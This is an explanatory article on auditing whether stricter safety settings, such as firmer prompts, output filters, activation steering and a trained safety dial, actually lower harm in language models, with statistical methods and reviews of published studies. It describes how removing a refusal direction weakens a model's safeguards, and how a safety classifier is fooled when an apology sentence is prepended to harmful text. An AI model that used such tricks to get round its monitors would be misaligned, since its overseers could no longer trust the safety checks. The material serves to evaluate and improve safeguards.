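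| Safeguards | Possible configurations | Random pairs needed | Tests needed (two per pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 149 | 298 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 299 | 598 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 598 | 1,196 |

Testing all 32 configurations of five safeguards takes fewer tests than sampling random pairs, and it settles whether the response is monotonic. With 20 safeguards, sampling random pairs avoids almost all the tests that an exhaustive check would need. These figures assume that the system gives the same verdict every time a test is repeated.

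Later researchers found testers that need fewer queries when *n* is large. The best one, from 2018, compares configurations that differ in several safeguards at once. It needs roughly √*n*/*ε*² queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while the edge tester needs about *n*/*ε*. On this rough comparison, the newer method needs fewer queries only when *n* is greater than 1/*ε*², which is 100 safeguards for *ε* = 0.1. Most operators have far fewer safeguards, so the edge tester should work well for them.

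Chen and colleagues proved that no tester can improve much on √*n* queries. For any constant *c* above zero, there is some *ε* for which every tester needs at least on the order of *n*^(1/2 − *c*) queries, even if it chooses each query based on earlier results. The best previous lower bound was about *n*^(1/3).

Their proof divides the configurations into a huge number of small regions and uses two kinds of functions. In the monotone functions, the output is constant within each region, while in the others it depends on one secret switch, which works in the right direction in about half the regions and in the wrong direction in the rest. A tester can tell the two kinds apart only by comparing configurations in the same region that differ in the secret switch. Flipping many more than √*n* switches at once usually leads out of the region, so each query can check only about √*n* of the *n* switches.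 Most of the proof rules out shortcuts that would check more.

All these methods let the tester choose which configurations to try. If she has results only from random configurations, the number she needs grows exponentially with √*n*/*ε*, according to the bounds that Naik collects. Two random configurations can rarely be ranked by strictness, because each usually has some safeguard on that the other has off. With 20 safeguards, only about 0.6% of random pairs can be ranked. An operator therefore can't expect to find reversals by searching records of configurations that happened to be in use.

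Many operators only want to know whether they can safely add one safeguard to the configuration they already run. For a given prompt, this takes one test of the current configuration and one more with each candidate safeguard added.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from the shop's traffic, runs each one under the mild and firm safety prompts, and finds no reversals. If a share *p* of all prompts had a reversal, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. For *p* = 0.1%, this is

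0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A higher share would make a clean result even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that reversals affect at most about 0.1% of prompts. In general, a clean result from *m* random pairs gives an upper limit of about 3/*m*, which is 1% for 300 pairs and 0.01% for 30,000.

The same calculation applies to combinations of safeguards. If 3,000 random pairs of combinations that differ in one safeguard contain no reversals, at most about 0.1% of all such pairs are reversals. With 20 safeguards, the function is then at most about 20 × 0.1% = 2% away from monotone.

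If the shop receives a million questions a month, a 0.1% limit on reversals still means that up to 1,000 of them could get a less safe answer under the firm prompt.

The calculation also assumes that the tester would recognise every reversal. If her judge detects only a share *q* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*mq*). The automated judge in the first section missed 73% of harmful omissions. A judge that missed the same share of reversals would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.37%.

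The 3,000 prompts must also be independent. Moshood and colleagues generated their 1,836 variants from fewer than 100 original prompts. Finding no failures in a set like that would be much weaker evidence than finding none in 1,836 unrelated prompts, because variants of the same request are likely to succeed or fail together.

Finally, the limit applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the prompts. If 5% of the shop's customers write in Tamil, the sample will contain about 150 Tamil prompts, and even a clean result on those can't lower the limit on the share of reversals in Tamil below about 2%. The result offers even less assurance about attackers, who will look for the few prompts on which the stricter setting fails.

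## Auditing a language model's safety setting statistically

A metamorphic test looks for individual prompts that a stricter setting handles less safely. An operator who has to choose between two settings usually also wants to know whether the harm rate rises, which is the average claim. A harm rate measured on a sample of prompts is uncertain, so an auditor needs statistics to distinguish a reversal from chance. The audit has five steps:

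1. Fix the claim before collecting any data.
2. Run the same prompts at every setting.
3. Repeat each prompt, because the model's answers are partly random.
4. Hide the setting from whoever, or whatever, judges the answers.
5. Compare the results prompt by prompt.

### Fixing the claim in advance

The auditor first writes down the prompts, the harm measure, the scoring rule, the planned analysis and the order of the settings. If she makes these choices after seeing the results, she can find a reversal, or avoid one, by trying alternatives until she gets the answer she expected.

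The scoring rule alone can change an audit's findings. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (software that wraps a model in extra steps, such as a second call that criticises the first answer). He published his hypotheses and scoring rules before collecting the data, and analysed 60,112 answers. Detecting refusals by keyword instead of using a language model as a judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

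A plan doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. A bug in Gringras's text-matching code produced a false gap of 48 percentage points, and he found the bug only by reading the raw answers next to their scores. An auditor should do the same before believing any large effect.

### Running the same prompts, more than once

If each setting gets its own prompts, one setting may get harder prompts by chance. Running the same prompts at every setting removes this source of error.

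The model's randomness can still change the verdict on a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. At a temperature of 0.3, 10% to 18% of prompts got different verdicts across the five runs, depending on the model. Even at a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% did.

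Some of these changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers in all five zero-temperature runs for 154 of the prompts, but the judge still gave mixed verdicts on nine of those prompts. An auditor can measure the combined noise from the model and the judge by running one setting twice and counting how many verdicts change.

The best number of repeats depends on the claim. For the case-by-case claim, the auditor needs many runs of each prompt. For the average claim, new prompts are usually worth more than repeats. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides sample-size formulas that allow for several answers per question. The reasoning is that repeats average out the randomness in the answers but not the differences between prompts. Suppose the change in harm between two settings has a variance of 0.10 per prompt, 0.06 from random answers and 0.04 from real differences between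 prompts. With 1,000 runs at each setting, the auditor can choose between these designs:

| Design | Variance of the average change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one run each | 0.10 / 1,000 | 1.0 points |
| 200 prompts, five runs each | (0.04 + 0.06/5) / 200 | 1.6 points |

Treating five runs of the same 200 prompts as 1,000 independent results will understate the uncertainty. The auditor should first calculate each prompt's share of harmful answers at each setting and then analyse the 200 differences between the two settings. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives tests for such clustered data. Taking a majority verdict for each prompt is simpler but can hide a reversal. For example, a prompt that produces harmful answers in 10% of runs at the mild setting and 30% at the strict one will usually get a majority verdict of "safe" at both.

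### Hiding the setting from the judge

A judge who knows that an answer came from the strict setting may expect it to be safe. Source labels can also bias language models used as judges. In one experiment in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), models compared two answers that both came from a language model, one of them falsely labeled as the output of traditional machine learning. With an ordinary judging prompt, the labels alone shifted the verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges often changed their verdicts in response to irrelevant cues about an answer's source or date, and seldom mentioned the cue in their explanations. A judge's explanation is therefore a poor check for this bias.

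The auditor should give the judge only the user's prompt and the final answer, in random order and under random identifiers. The auditor should withhold the system prompt because it reveals the setting. Gringras also removed traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model. Even with this blinding, an answer may still reveal the strict setting through wording typical of it.

### Comparing neighbouring settings

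McNemar's test compares two settings on the same prompts. It uses only the prompts whose verdict differs between the settings, because the others give no information about which setting is safer. Let *b* be the number of prompts that are harmful only at the stricter setting, and *c* the number that are harmful only at the looser one. If the two harm rates are equal, a changed verdict is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test computes the probability that *b* + *c* tosses would give at least *b* heads.

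Suppose the shop ranks four safety prompts from A (loosest) to D (strictest) and tries all of them on 500 questions, once each.

| Comparison | Harmful only at the stricter setting | Harmful only at the looser setting | Chance of at least this many new harmful answers if the rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 31 | Over 99% |
| B to C | 14 | 20 | 89% |
| C to D | 27 | 12 | 1.2% |

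Harm seems to rise by 3 percentage points from C to D, since (27 − 12)/500 = 3%. But the auditor made three comparisons, so the results need a correction. The Holm correction, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, compares the smallest probability with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one is not below its threshold. Here the smallest probability, 1.2%, is below 5%/3 = 1.7%, so the auditor can report a reversal between C and D.

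*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) used this combination to compare three wordings of a document-classification prompt. It also used Cochran's Q, which tests whether all the prompts have the same success rate. The result of that test does not depend on the order of the settings, so it cannot distinguish a large fall in harm from a large rise.

### Fitting all the settings at once

Tests that compare neighbouring settings can miss a rise that is spread over several steps. Suppose one question gets 100 runs at each of four settings, and the numbers of harmful answers are 9, 13, 17 and 23. No single step is statistically significant, although the number of harmful answers more than doubles from the first setting to the last.

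Isotonic regression uses all the settings together to find the harm rates that best fit the data without rising as the setting gets stricter. Whenever a stricter setting has a higher rate than the looser one next to it, the method replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until no rise is left. In this example, it merges all four settings at 15.5%. The unconstrained fit is the observed rates.

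The auditor then measures how much worse the constrained fit is:

*D* = 2 × (log-likelihood of the observed rates − log-likelihood of the constrained rates).

The log-likelihood of a set of rates is the logarithm of the probability of the observed data given those rates. *D* is zero when the observed rates never rise, and here it is 8.2. If the true rates were equal at all four settings, a value at least this large would occur about 2% of the time, so the data are good evidence of a reversal somewhere in the sequence.

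The distribution of *D* depends on the true rates, which are unknown. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, used simulation to address this when testing whether stronger models are more likely to answer benchmark questions correctly. They ran six models 20 times on each question. They then simulated 217 monotonic patterns 200,000 times each, took the pattern that gave the observed *D* the highest probability, and flagged the question if that probability was 5% or less. With Qwen3 models, they flagged 8% of the questions in one mathematics benchmark and 56% in a set of graduate-level science questions.

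One flagged question asked for the name of a fallacy, and two of the options, "irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi", mean the same thing. The answer key accepted only the first, so models that chose the second were marked wrong. An apparent reversal in a safety audit could also come from a scoring error. Hu and colleagues also ranked the models by their scores on the same data, but the formal guarantee of their test assumes the order was fixed beforehand.

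Their simulation treats the counts at different settings as independent, which is reasonable for repeated runs of a single prompt. When many prompts each run once at every setting, the counts are correlated. In that case, the auditor can shuffle the setting labels within each prompt a few thousand times and see how often *D* is at least as large as the observed value. The fit is most useful for a control with many settings, such as steering strength (the multiplier on a vector added to a model's internal activations).

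Another test with a similar name assumes that the response is monotonic, which is what the audit is supposed to check. *Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data* (2020) describes this test, which compares only two possibilities: a set of averages are all equal, or they follow a monotonic order. Harm rates of 40%, 20% and 25% could give a significant result because of the large initial fall, even though the rate then rises, and an auditor could mistake this for proof that the control is monotonic.

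### Testing that a stricter setting is no worse

If none of these tests finds a reversal, the control may be monotonic, or the audit may have been too small to detect one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant result is consistent with both explanations. For instance, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two ways of choosing video frames for a model on 200 questions. Only the first method was right on 18 questions, and only the second was right on 17, but a test of that size had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least 8.3 percentage points.

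In a non-inferiority test, the auditor chooses a tolerance margin, the largest rise in harm that she would still count as no worse. She then tests the hypothesis that the true rise is at least that large. If she rejects it, she can say that the stricter setting is no worse within the margin. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because she starts by assuming that the stricter setting is worse.

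On *n* prompts, the change in the harm rate is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Adding and subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a range with a 5% chance of error at each end. The next table applies a 2-point margin to four invented audits. The second and third audits are the shop's comparisons from B to C and from C to D.

| Prompts | *b* | *c* | Change in harm rate | Range | Verdict |
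|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −10.4 to +10.4 points | Inconclusive |
| 500 | 14 | 20 | −1.2 points | −3.1 to +0.7 points | No worse, within the margin |
| 500 | 27 | 12 | +3.0 points | +1.0 to +5.0 points | Reversal |
| 10,000 | 330 | 250 | +0.8 points | +0.4 to +1.2 points | Reversal, but within the margin |

Neither of the first two audits finds a significant reversal, but only the second rules out a large one. The last finds a real but small rise. Gringras reported a similar result for one of his scaffolds, which reduced measured safety by 0.8 points, a statistically significant reduction but within his margin of 2 points. Under the strict definition of monotonicity, even a small rise is a reversal, so an auditor should report both that the rise is significant and that it is within the margin.

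An average over several models can also hide reversals. Another of Gringras's scaffolds, which splits a question into parts, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points on a test of whether models resist telling users what they want to hear, but raised Llama 4's score by 18.8 points. An auditor should therefore apply the margin to each model separately.

The auditor has to set the margin before she sees the data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) bases it on the smallest difference of practical interest and uses a stricter 2.5% chance of error. In a safety audit, the margin should also depend on the initial harm rate. Allowing a 2-point rise may be reasonable when half the answers are harmful, but when only 4% are, it would allow 50% more harmful answers. Margins also add up across steps. If each of three steps may add 2 points, the strictest setting could be 6 points worse than the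 loosest, so the auditor should also compare those two settings directly.

An auditor can claim that every step is within the margin only if every comparison passes. She doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because each extra comparison makes it harder to pass them all by luck.

If people disagree about the margin, the auditor can report the smallest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of whether language models can report on their own computations. For the move from B to C, the smallest supported margin is 0.7 points.

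### How many prompts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a 5-point rise in a harm rate near 50%. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With different prompts at each setting, the number she needs per setting is about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,240.

With the same prompts at both settings, the number depends on how many outcomes change. Let *d* be the share of prompts whose verdict changes in either direction, and *δ* the rise to detect. The auditor then needs

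*n* = (1.645√*d* + 0.842√(*d* − *δ*²))² / *δ*².

If 10% of prompts change outcome (7.5% becoming harmful and 2.5% becoming harmless), the comparison needs about 245 prompts, or 490 runs instead of 2,480.

| Rise to detect | Unpaired, per setting | Paired, 10% change | Paired, 20% change | Paired, 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,240 | 245 | 490 | 740 |
| 2 points | 7,730 | 1,540 | 3,090 | 4,630 |
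| 1 point | 30,900 | 6,180 | 12,360 | 18,550 |

Roughly the same sample sizes apply when the test allows a tolerance margin. If the two settings are equally safe and 10% of prompts change outcome between them, an auditor needs about 245 paired prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the stricter setting is no more than 5 percentage points worse. The auditor can estimate the share of prompts that change outcome with a small pilot.

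Pairing saved less in a comparison of real models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed a little under half as many prompts as an unpaired one. Two settings of one model should agree more often than two different models, so the saving in a safety audit is probably larger.

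Kotawala also describes an easy mistake with power calculators. Many handle only unpaired comparisons, and users may try to adapt the answer for paired ones by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two sets of results. In his example, three of five common formulas and tools then give 515 prompts when the correct number is 1,028.

### A worked audit of 48 combinations

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* includes a table of results that auditors can use for practice. Its author, Perry Abdulkadir, wanted to find the best guardrail for the open model Mistral-7B and wasn't testing monotonicity. He wrote four safety instructions, two against jailbreaks and two against malware, and combined each of the 16 ways of switching them on or off with three filter modes, called "none", "mild" and "strict". He ran all 48 combinations on 50 malware requests,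 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts, and used a classifier to decide which responses were harmful.

Without a filter or any added instruction, the attack success rate on malware requests was 48%. Adding instructions should have lowered the rate or left it unchanged, but it was higher with eight of the 15 combinations, lower with five and the same with two. The highest rate was 60%, with one jailbreak instruction and both malware instructions.

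The apparent 12-point reversal is a rise from 24 to 30 harmful responses out of 50. An unpaired comparison gives a standard error of 9.9 points, and a rise at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Abdulkadir doesn't publish verdicts for individual prompts, so nobody can calculate McNemar's test exactly. The strongest possible evidence for a reversal would be six prompts whose responses became harmful and none whose responses became harmless, which has a probability of (1/2)⁶ = 1.6% by chance. Multiplying by 15, because the auditor picked out the worst of 15 combinations, gives 23%. The rise is therefore consistent with chance, whatever the verdicts on individual prompts were.

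Higher rates in eight of the 15 comparisons are not strong evidence either. All 15 use the same baseline, so a few lucky baseline results would make many of the combinations look worse.

One pattern in the grid is worth testing on several hundred new prompts. Each instruction appears in eight of the 16 combinations, and each of those can be paired with a combination that is the same except that it lacks the instruction. Without a filter, adding the first jailbreak instruction raised the malware rate in six of the eight pairs and left it unchanged in the other two, for an average rise of 5.3 points. This is weak evidence, because an auditor who noticed the pattern afterwards would have to allow for having looked at four instructions. Under the "mild" filter, the instruction made almost no difference.

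Abdulkadir's experiment used only 50 prompts, which was too few to answer the question. An unpaired comparison of that size needs a rise of about 25 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A paired comparison in which 10% to 20% of outcomes change needs a rise of 11 to 16 points.

### Two faults in the design

The labels on the filter modes are reversed, an error like the one in Azure's threshold labels. "Mild" mode replaces any response with a risk score of 0.5 or more, while "strict" mode replaces only those that score 0.8 or more. "Mild" therefore blocks everything that "strict" blocks and more. The next table shows the averages for the 15 combinations of instructions that have results for all three modes, with the modes in order of how much they block.

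| Filter mode | Blocks at a score of | Malware requests | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.1% | 98.0% | 39.7% |
| "Strict" | 0.8 | 47.5% | 92.4% | 28.1% |
| "Mild" | 0.5 | 43.7% | 89.7% | 22.4% |

In this order, the measured harm rate falls at every step on all three prompt sets. An auditor who ranked the modes by their labels would report a reversal from "mild" to "strict" on all three.

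Abdulkadir's summary could also mislead readers about the labels. He reports that moving from no filter to "strict" cut the malware rate by about 10 points. That is true for the combination with no added instructions, but the average reduction across all 15 combinations was under 3 points.

The second fault is that one classifier is both filter and judge. Abdulkadir acknowledges this as a source of bias, but the results suggest a more serious problem. In "mild" mode, the system replaces every response that scores at least 0.5 with a fixed refusal, and the same classifier then scores the final output. Abdulkadir doesn't state the score at which a response counts as harmful. If it is 0.5, the usual choice, then any output counted as harmful must be a refusal, because every original answer that passed the filter scored below 0.5.

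All of the measured 43.7% would then be refusals that the classifier labelled harmful. Without a filter, the classifier flagged about 50.1% of responses, so roughly that share became refusals in "mild" mode. It must have flagged about 43.7/50.1 = 87% of those refusals. The same calculation gives 92% for jailbreaks and 56% for harmless prompts. The 43.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how often users received malware.

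The classifier scores the prompt and the response together, so a request for malware might make an exchange look harmful even when the reply is a refusal. But its training data should have prevented this. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in that dataset, WildGuardMix, were labelled unharmful. The classifier may have learned to judge prompts instead of responses, or the code may have scored the wrong text. Reading a few dozen of the flagged refusals would probably show which.

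Fixing this fault would not have made the measurement valid, because an audit needs a judge that is independent of the filter. If the classifier had recognised refusals as harmless, the measured harm rate in "mild" mode would have been zero, even if the filter had let through a lot of malware that the classifier couldn't recognise.

### How often automated judges are wrong

Even an independent judge makes mistakes, and studies differ on whether it more often misses harmful responses or flags safe ones. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a language-model judge with people who didn't know which model or defence had produced each response. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts checked 270 responses and found 26 harmful ones that the judge had missed and 10 false alarms. The published precision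 implies that about 195 of the responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

Automated judges do much worse on hard cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human verdicts on responses to attacks on four open models. An automated judge had flagged every response as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges were little better than chance at separating the harmful responses from the harmless ones, and combining their verdicts didn't solve the problem. These figures exaggerate the error rate in an ordinary audit, because the sample left out the many plain refusals that judges classify easily. But a reversal may well depend on responses as difficult as these.

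*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), judges also tend to overrate empty agreement, such as a promise of step-by-step instructions that never follow.

If a judge has the same error rates at both settings, it can hide a reversal but can create one only by chance. The measured change equals the true change multiplied by the difference between the judge's detection rate and its false alarm rate. With the error rates from *SARSteer*, a true 5-point rise would be measured as 4.2 points, so the auditor would need more prompts to detect it.

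Errors that differ between settings are more dangerous, and refusal wording can cause them. Feng and colleagues added the sentence "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request." to the start of harmful responses, leaving the harmful content unchanged. The safety classifier WildGuard caught 67% of the original responses but only about 30% of the altered ones, because the added sentence changed its verdict from harmful to harmless on 38% of the whole set. Adding irrelevant sentences had almost no effect. LlamaGuard 3 and Qwen3Guard had the same weakness, but less severely, and two classifiers trained on more varied safe responses were much less affected.

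A firmer safety prompt may well make a model apologise more often, including in answers that go on to give harmful help. Suppose the true harm rate rises from 10% under the shop's mild prompt to 15% under the firm one, and every harmful answer under the firm prompt begins with such an apology. If false alarms are negligible, WildGuard would flag 6.7% of answers under the mild prompt and about 4.5% under the firm one, so harm would appear to fall when it had risen. Blinding can't prevent this, because the apology is part of the answer.

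The auditor can correct for such errors if people check a random sample of answers from each setting, including answers that the judge called safe. The corrected harm rate is

(measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose the judge flags 20% of responses as harmful under the mild prompt and 22% under the firm one. Human checks show that its detection rate is 95% and its false alarm rate 5% under the mild prompt, but 75% and 3% under the firm one. The corrected harm rates are 16.7% and 26.4%, so the corrected rise is nearly 10 points instead of 2.

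The correction is only as precise as the human checks. If the 75% comes from 50 harmful answers, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 63% to 87%, which puts the harm rate under the firm prompt between about 23% and 32%. The reversal is still clear in this example, but this uncertainty could easily hide a real rise of 2 or 3 points.

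## What happens when refusal and caution are turned up in language models

An operator who runs an open model on her own machines can make it more cautious without retraining it or rewriting its prompt. She can use activation steering, which changes the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. She can set the change to any strength, so it is easy to test many settings. Such tests have produced conflicting results. Refusals rise with strength in some experiments until the model refuses nearly everything, but in others, steering more strongly towards refusal makes harmful answers more common.

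### How activation steering works

A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. To find a refusal direction, researchers run the model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

*r* = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests).

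In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used 180 harmful and 180 harmless requests. They recorded activations at the last five tokens before the model begins its answer, which gave five candidate directions per layer. Without using the model's answers, their method picks the candidate that best meets two criteria. Adding it to the activations for harmless requests should make them resemble those for harmful requests, and removing it from the activations for harmful requests should do the opposite.

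To steer the model, the operator adds a multiple of *r* to the activations *x* while the model is running:

*x*′ = *x* + *αr*.

The multiplier *α* is the steering strength. Steering raises the refusal component of *x*, the part that lies along *r*, by *α* times the length of *r*, whatever the prompt. If the model's chance of refusing depends only on this component and never falls as the component rises, then a higher strength never makes refusal less likely on any prompt. If refusals also do no harm and the remaining answers get no worse, the control is monotonic case by case.

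Suppose a model has only two activations. Harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), so the difference, *r*, is (4, 0). A disguised harmful request that the model would normally answer sits at (2, 6). Adding *r* at strengths of 1, 2 and 3 raises its first number to 6, 10 and 14. Ordinary requests produce values around 1 to 5, so training rarely exposes the later layers to values near 14. The linear account assumes that 14 still pushes those layers toward refusal more strongly than 6 does.

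### A stronger push that made models less safe

Siu and colleagues tested whether steering could restore refusals in five weakly aligned models, which comply with many harmful requests. They made three of these by removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Other developers made the remaining two, Dolphin and Lexi, by retraining Llama 3.1 8B to answer requests that the original refuses. Siu and colleagues then searched each model for a refusal direction and steered along it at strengths 1, 2 and 3. They used 512 harmful and 512 harmless prompts.

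At steering strength 1, attack success fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, with little effect on false refusals. Beyond that, the response was non-monotonic in all five models. Lexi became safer at strength 1, but at strength 2 it was about as harmful as with no steering. In Gemma-2-9B, more attacks succeeded at strengths 2 and 3 than with no steering.

Gemma's false refusals also fell at strengths 2 and 3. Gemma seems to have become more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, since a model that was producing gibberish would probably have given fewer harmful answers.

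Siu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that refusal isn't a linear function of the activations, even allowing for a constant baseline, so a long enough step in a straight line can leave the region where the model refuses. The other is that a difference of averages doesn't properly capture the structure behind refusal, so a small step may help while a large one takes the model off course.

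Their steering formula is relevant to both explanations. It replaces a prompt's refusal component instead of adding to it:

*x*′ = *x* − (the part of *x* along *r*) + (the part of the harmless average along *r*) + *αr*.

Strength 1 therefore gives every prompt the average refusal component of a harmful request. In the two-number example this is 5, and strengths 2 and 3 set it to 9 and 13. The reversals appeared at the strengths that overshoot the normal range. Strengths 1, 2 and 3 are in order, but strength 1 isn't stricter than no steering for every prompt, since a prompt that starts at 7 would drop to 5.

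Siu and colleagues weakened three of the models themselves by removing the refusal direction, which gave every prompt the same component along it. Harmful and harmless requests can no longer differ in that direction at the layer where it was removed, so a new search there can only find a different direction. This makes the second explanation more plausible for those three models, but it doesn't account for Lexi, which lost its refusals through ordinary retraining.

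The experiment shows that reversals happen, but it is weaker evidence of how often. Siu and colleagues tried three strengths on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plotted the results without giving exact rates, and reported no repeat runs or error margins. With 512 prompts, a gap of less than about 6 points between two strengths could be due to chance. They used a single classifier, LlamaGuard 3, to determine which attacks had succeeded.

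Strength 1 had a much larger effect on ordinary models. With the same formula, it made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B refuse 98% of harmless requests, while Llama-3.1-70B refused only 30%. An operator can't assume that a strength tested on one model will produce the same amount of caution in another.

### Sweeps in which refusals rose

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered models that still had their safety training. They computed 11 refusal directions, each for a different reason to decline, such as hate speech, help with crimes, or a request too incomplete to answer. The directions were far from identical, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet steering more strongly along any of them had much the same effect, making the models refuse both harmful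 and harmless requests more often.

The table gives three of the directions for Gemma-2-9B. Each cell shows the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless requests refused.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 95% / 25% | 97% / 59% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Help with crimes | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
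| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |

Across all 11 directions, the sweeps for Gemma and Llama-3-8B contain 77 steps from one strength to the next. Refusals of harmful requests fell in only three steps, by one or two requests out of 100. These dips are too small to mean much, since Joad and colleagues report two different refusal rates for one direction at strength 100, 92% in one table and 98% in another.

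These sweeps measure refusals, but total harm might increase at stricter settings. Raising the strength from 10 to 60 along the general safety direction stopped the model from answering 5 more harmful requests out of 100, but made it refuse 74 more harmless ones out of 100. If a false refusal does at least 7% as much harm as answering a harmful request, the stricter setting does more harm on this test set. The break-even point would be lower in ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer.

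### Falling refusals in the same study

Joad and colleagues also steered with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each type of refusal, they averaged the directions of the ten features most closely associated with it. They write that raising the steering strength "monotonically raises both" kinds of refusal. Their detailed results support this for Gemma, where both rates rose at every step for all 11 directions, but not for Llama.

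| Direction in Llama | Harmful refused at 1.0 | At 1.1 | At 1.2 | Harmless refused at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 97% | 92% | 77% | 95% |
| Unqualified advice | 96% | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 98% | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Help with crimes | 60% | 55% | 59% | 98% |
| Treating the model as human | 56% | 66% | 68% | 81% |

When strength increased from 1.0 to 1.2, the model refused fewer harmful requests along seven of the 11 directions. The largest drop, 20 requests out of 100, is too big to be due to chance. Along the crime direction, the model at strength 1.2 refused nearly every harmless request but only 59% of the harmful ones.

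Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. Refusals of harmful requests therefore started at 50%. With the incomplete-request, advice and hate-speech directions, they rose to over 95% and then fell, much as safety did in *COSMIC*. Harm may not have risen as refusals fell, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless or incoherent. A tester would have to read the answers to find out.

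The study also supports the idea that a single difference of averages misses part of the structure. On a mixed set of requests, removing the general safety direction stopped only 14% of Llama's refusals and 2% of Gemma's, while removing a direction computed from all 11 types together stopped 70% and 81%.

### A safety dial built into the model

In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a control into the model instead of adding a vector afterwards. They found the three layers whose activations best separate harmful from harmless requests. In each layer, they kept the original block of weights as a "general expert" and added three copies, which they trained on 1,000 harmful requests as "safety experts". They then trained a small network, called a router, to set how much each expert contributes for a given input.

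The operator adjusts this decision with a safety temperature *τ* between 0 and 1. The router gives each expert *i* a score *R*ᵢ, and the expert's weight is proportional to

exp((*R*ᵢ + *Δ*ᵢ) / *T*), where *T* = 1.5^(1 − |2*τ* − 1|) − 1 + *δ*.

The bias *Δ*ᵢ is (0.5 − *τ*)*C* for the general expert and (*τ* − 0.5)*C*/(*N* − 1) for each safety expert, where *N* is the number of experts and *C* is a constant. Raising *τ* therefore favours the safety experts. The model uses only the two experts with the highest weights. The divisor *T* controls how decisively the router chooses. It is largest at *τ* = 0.5, which allows a mixture, and close to zero at either end, where the leading expert gets almost all the weight. (The tiny constant *δ* prevents division by zero.)

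The bias always moves in the right direction, but the divisor can undo its effect on a particular request. The table shows the safety expert's weight when there are only two experts, one general and one safety, and the router's scores for them differ by 0.5.

| Router's preference | *C* | *τ* = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety expert | 0.4 | about 100% | 79% | 73% | 96% | about 100% |
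| General expert | 0.4 | about 0% | 4% | 27% | 21% | about 0% |
| General expert | 1 | about 0% | 1% | 27% | 50% | about 100% |

The second row could describe a disguised harmful request that the router misclassifies as harmless. As the operator turns the dial from the middle to the top, the safety expert's weight drops from 27% to almost zero. This happens because the bias is too small to put the safety expert ahead, and the shrinking divisor increases the leading expert's advantage. With the larger *C* in the third row, the bias is large enough to outweigh the router's error, and the safety expert's weight rises throughout.

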